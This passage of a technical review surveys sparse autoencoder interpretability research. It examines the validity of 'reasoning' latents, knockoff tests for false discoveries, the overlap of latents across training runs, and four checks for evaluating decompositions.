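Per-input entropy would probably have the same bias, since it also favours strong activations over weak ones. But the theorem assumes, without showing, that reasoning is spread over many directions. If a network represented a kind of reasoning along one strong direction, L1 would keep that direction as easily as it keeps one for the word "wait". Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

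The experiments tested the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of the tokens most associated with each latent into ordinary text made 45% to 90% of the latents significantly more active, depending on the combination. That range includes small effects and counts the strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens. In the 14 combinations that the main results cover, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of latents.

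A second test covered up to 20 of the remaining latents in each of those combinations, or 248 in total. Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each latent detects and wrote counterexamples in up to ten rounds. Some were texts without reasoning that still activated the latent to at least half its maximum. Others were paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but lowered activation to less than 5% of the maximum. None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

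This is strong evidence against labelling a latent "reasoning" just because it is more active on reasoning text. It is weaker evidence that these latents are unusually bad, because a persistent search might also find counterexamples to the labels of latents for simpler concepts, such as French text. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many latents, which testing them one at a time would miss.

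They also amplified three of the latents in Gemma-3-12B, and none improved the model's accuracy on mathematics or science questions. Amplifying one lowered accuracy on four-choice science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. This is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the change may have disrupted the model's answers in general rather than just its reasoning.

### A test for false discoveries

With tens of thousands of latents, some will appear related to any given concept by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, November 2025) addresses this problem with a statistical method called knockoffs, which creates a fake copy of every latent. The copies have the same correlations with each other as the real latents do, but they contain no extra information about the concept. If a latent predicts the concept no better than its copy does, its apparent usefulness may be due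 to chance.

The test used an SAE for layer 3 of Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active latents out of 32,768, added their copies, and trained a classifier on all 1,024 with an L1 penalty on its weights. Each latent's score W is the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's weight. The method then finds the lowest threshold t for which

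(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Latents unrelated to sentiment should score below their copies as often as above them, so the number that score well below gives an estimate of how many score well above by chance. The threshold was a margin of 0.158, and 129 latents passed. At most 11 can have scored below their copies by that margin, since 12 would give a ratio of (12 + 1)/129, just over the limit of 0.1.

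If the method's assumptions hold, about 13 or fewer of the 129 should be false discoveries on average. However, the copies came from a Gaussian distribution, and sparse latents are far from Gaussian because they are often exactly zero. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was also measured on sentences it had trained on.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about the task and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the 75% doesn't follow. A monosemantic latent for sport could fail the test because it has nothing to do with sentiment, and a useful latent could fail because another one carries the same information. A polysemantic latent could pass if one of its meanings helps predict sentiment. The test helps decide which latents are related to a task, but it doesn't show which ones are interpretable.

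### Different starting values, different latents

If an SAE finds a layer's true features, training it again from different random starting values should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize their total similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

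By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer, and about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Leask and colleagues found a match for 94% of latents, but Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier work with such high figures used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs. In their own tests, larger dictionaries overlapped less, longer training increased the overlap, and SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. No one seems to have measured the overlap for an entropy penalty. It might be lower than with L1, because the latent that comes to dominate can depend on the starting values.

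Latents that appear in only one SAE can still be meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1, although its matched latent in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. On average, though, latents found in more of the SAEs had better descriptions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable latents account for most of an SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, they covered a similar subspace each time, but different SAEs divided it up differently. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces part of the instability to a few extremely large activations, because different SAEs use different latents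 to reconstruct their main direction.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that agreement between runs is necessary for finding the true features. If two runs produce different complete lists of features, at least one list is wrong. But agreement doesn't prove that the features are correct, because a loss that rewards a merged latent will reward it in every run.

Jedryszek and Crook tried to make SAEs more consistent by penalizing the squares of the weights (*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, March 2026). The decoder's directions had a fixed length, so in practice the penalty acted on the encoder. They trained TopK SAEs from three different initializations on layer 3 of Pythia-70M.

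| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving latents shared between runs | under 2% | about 35% |
| Surviving latents at k = 40 | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Latents with a valid description, out of 300 | 300 | 185 |
| Successful steering attempts | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 555 (13.0%) |

The penalty eliminated about 90% of the latents, so much of the increase in the shared percentage comes from a smaller total. But the number of shared latents also rose, from fewer than 330 to about 590 (35% of 1,699). The improvement in steering is less certain, because Jedryszek and Crook tested steering only with latents that had a valid description. If we count the other 115 latents as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 72 out of 900, or 8.0%, and the improvement could easily be chance.

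Average interpretability scores hardly changed. Jedryszek and Crook suspect most of the benefit comes from settling on a suitable dictionary size, but they didn't compare their result with an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 latents.

### Discovering unknown concepts

An unreliable latent can still be a useful clue. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that most of the disappointing results for SAEs come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept. In one evaluation on 113 tasks, classifiers using SAE latents did no better than classifiers using the model's activations directly. In another, asking a model to include a concept worked better than steering it with a latent. Peng and colleagues find both results unsurprising, because an SAE's code can't contain more information than the activations it came from, and language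 models are trained to follow instructions.

SAEs have an advantage when nobody knows which concept to look for. To find out what makes people click on headlines, Movva and other researchers trained an SAE on vectors that represent whole texts, picked the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or direct prompting did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

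In the second main example, Lindsey and colleagues studied how a language model writes rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes in advance, and experiments in which the researchers changed the latents supported the idea.

Unreliable latents do less harm in this kind of work because researchers can test a concept without the latent that led them to it. If they suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label the headlines for that topic and check. The hypothesis may fail if the latent also responded to something unrelated.

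This protects against false discoveries but not missed ones. If one latent covers two topics and only one attracts clicks, its link to clicks may be too weak to notice. Peng and colleagues themselves credit the SAE's success to its precise concepts. If the "rabbit" latent had fired on all animals, it would have been poor evidence that the model had planned a particular rhyme. The argument also doesn't help anyone who needs a latent to detect every case of a known concept, which some researchers consider the most important kind of task. Peng and colleagues accept that view as reasonable and don't rule out that SAEs will become competitive at such tasks too.

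### Four checks for a low-entropy decomposition

None of these checks depends on how the decomposition was made, so they apply equally to SAEs and matrix factorisations.

- Held-out explanation: Write each latent's description from one set of texts and test it on another, using examples from the whole range of activations. If a second meaning accounts for 10% of a latent's activations, a random sample of 15 will miss it about 21% of the time, and a sample of 50 about 0.5% of the time. The test should also include texts written to mislead, such as ordinary text containing "wait".
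- Causal intervention: Change one latent at a time and see whether the model's output changes as the description predicts. A random direction of the same size should not have the same effect.
- Random baseline: Repeat the scoring on a network with random weights and on a decomposition with random directions. The useful result is the difference between the scores, since the baselines can score highly too.
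- Repeat training: Train with several different starting values and report how many latents recur. If single latents don't recur but their subspace does, describing the subspace as a whole may be more accurate than naming its latents.
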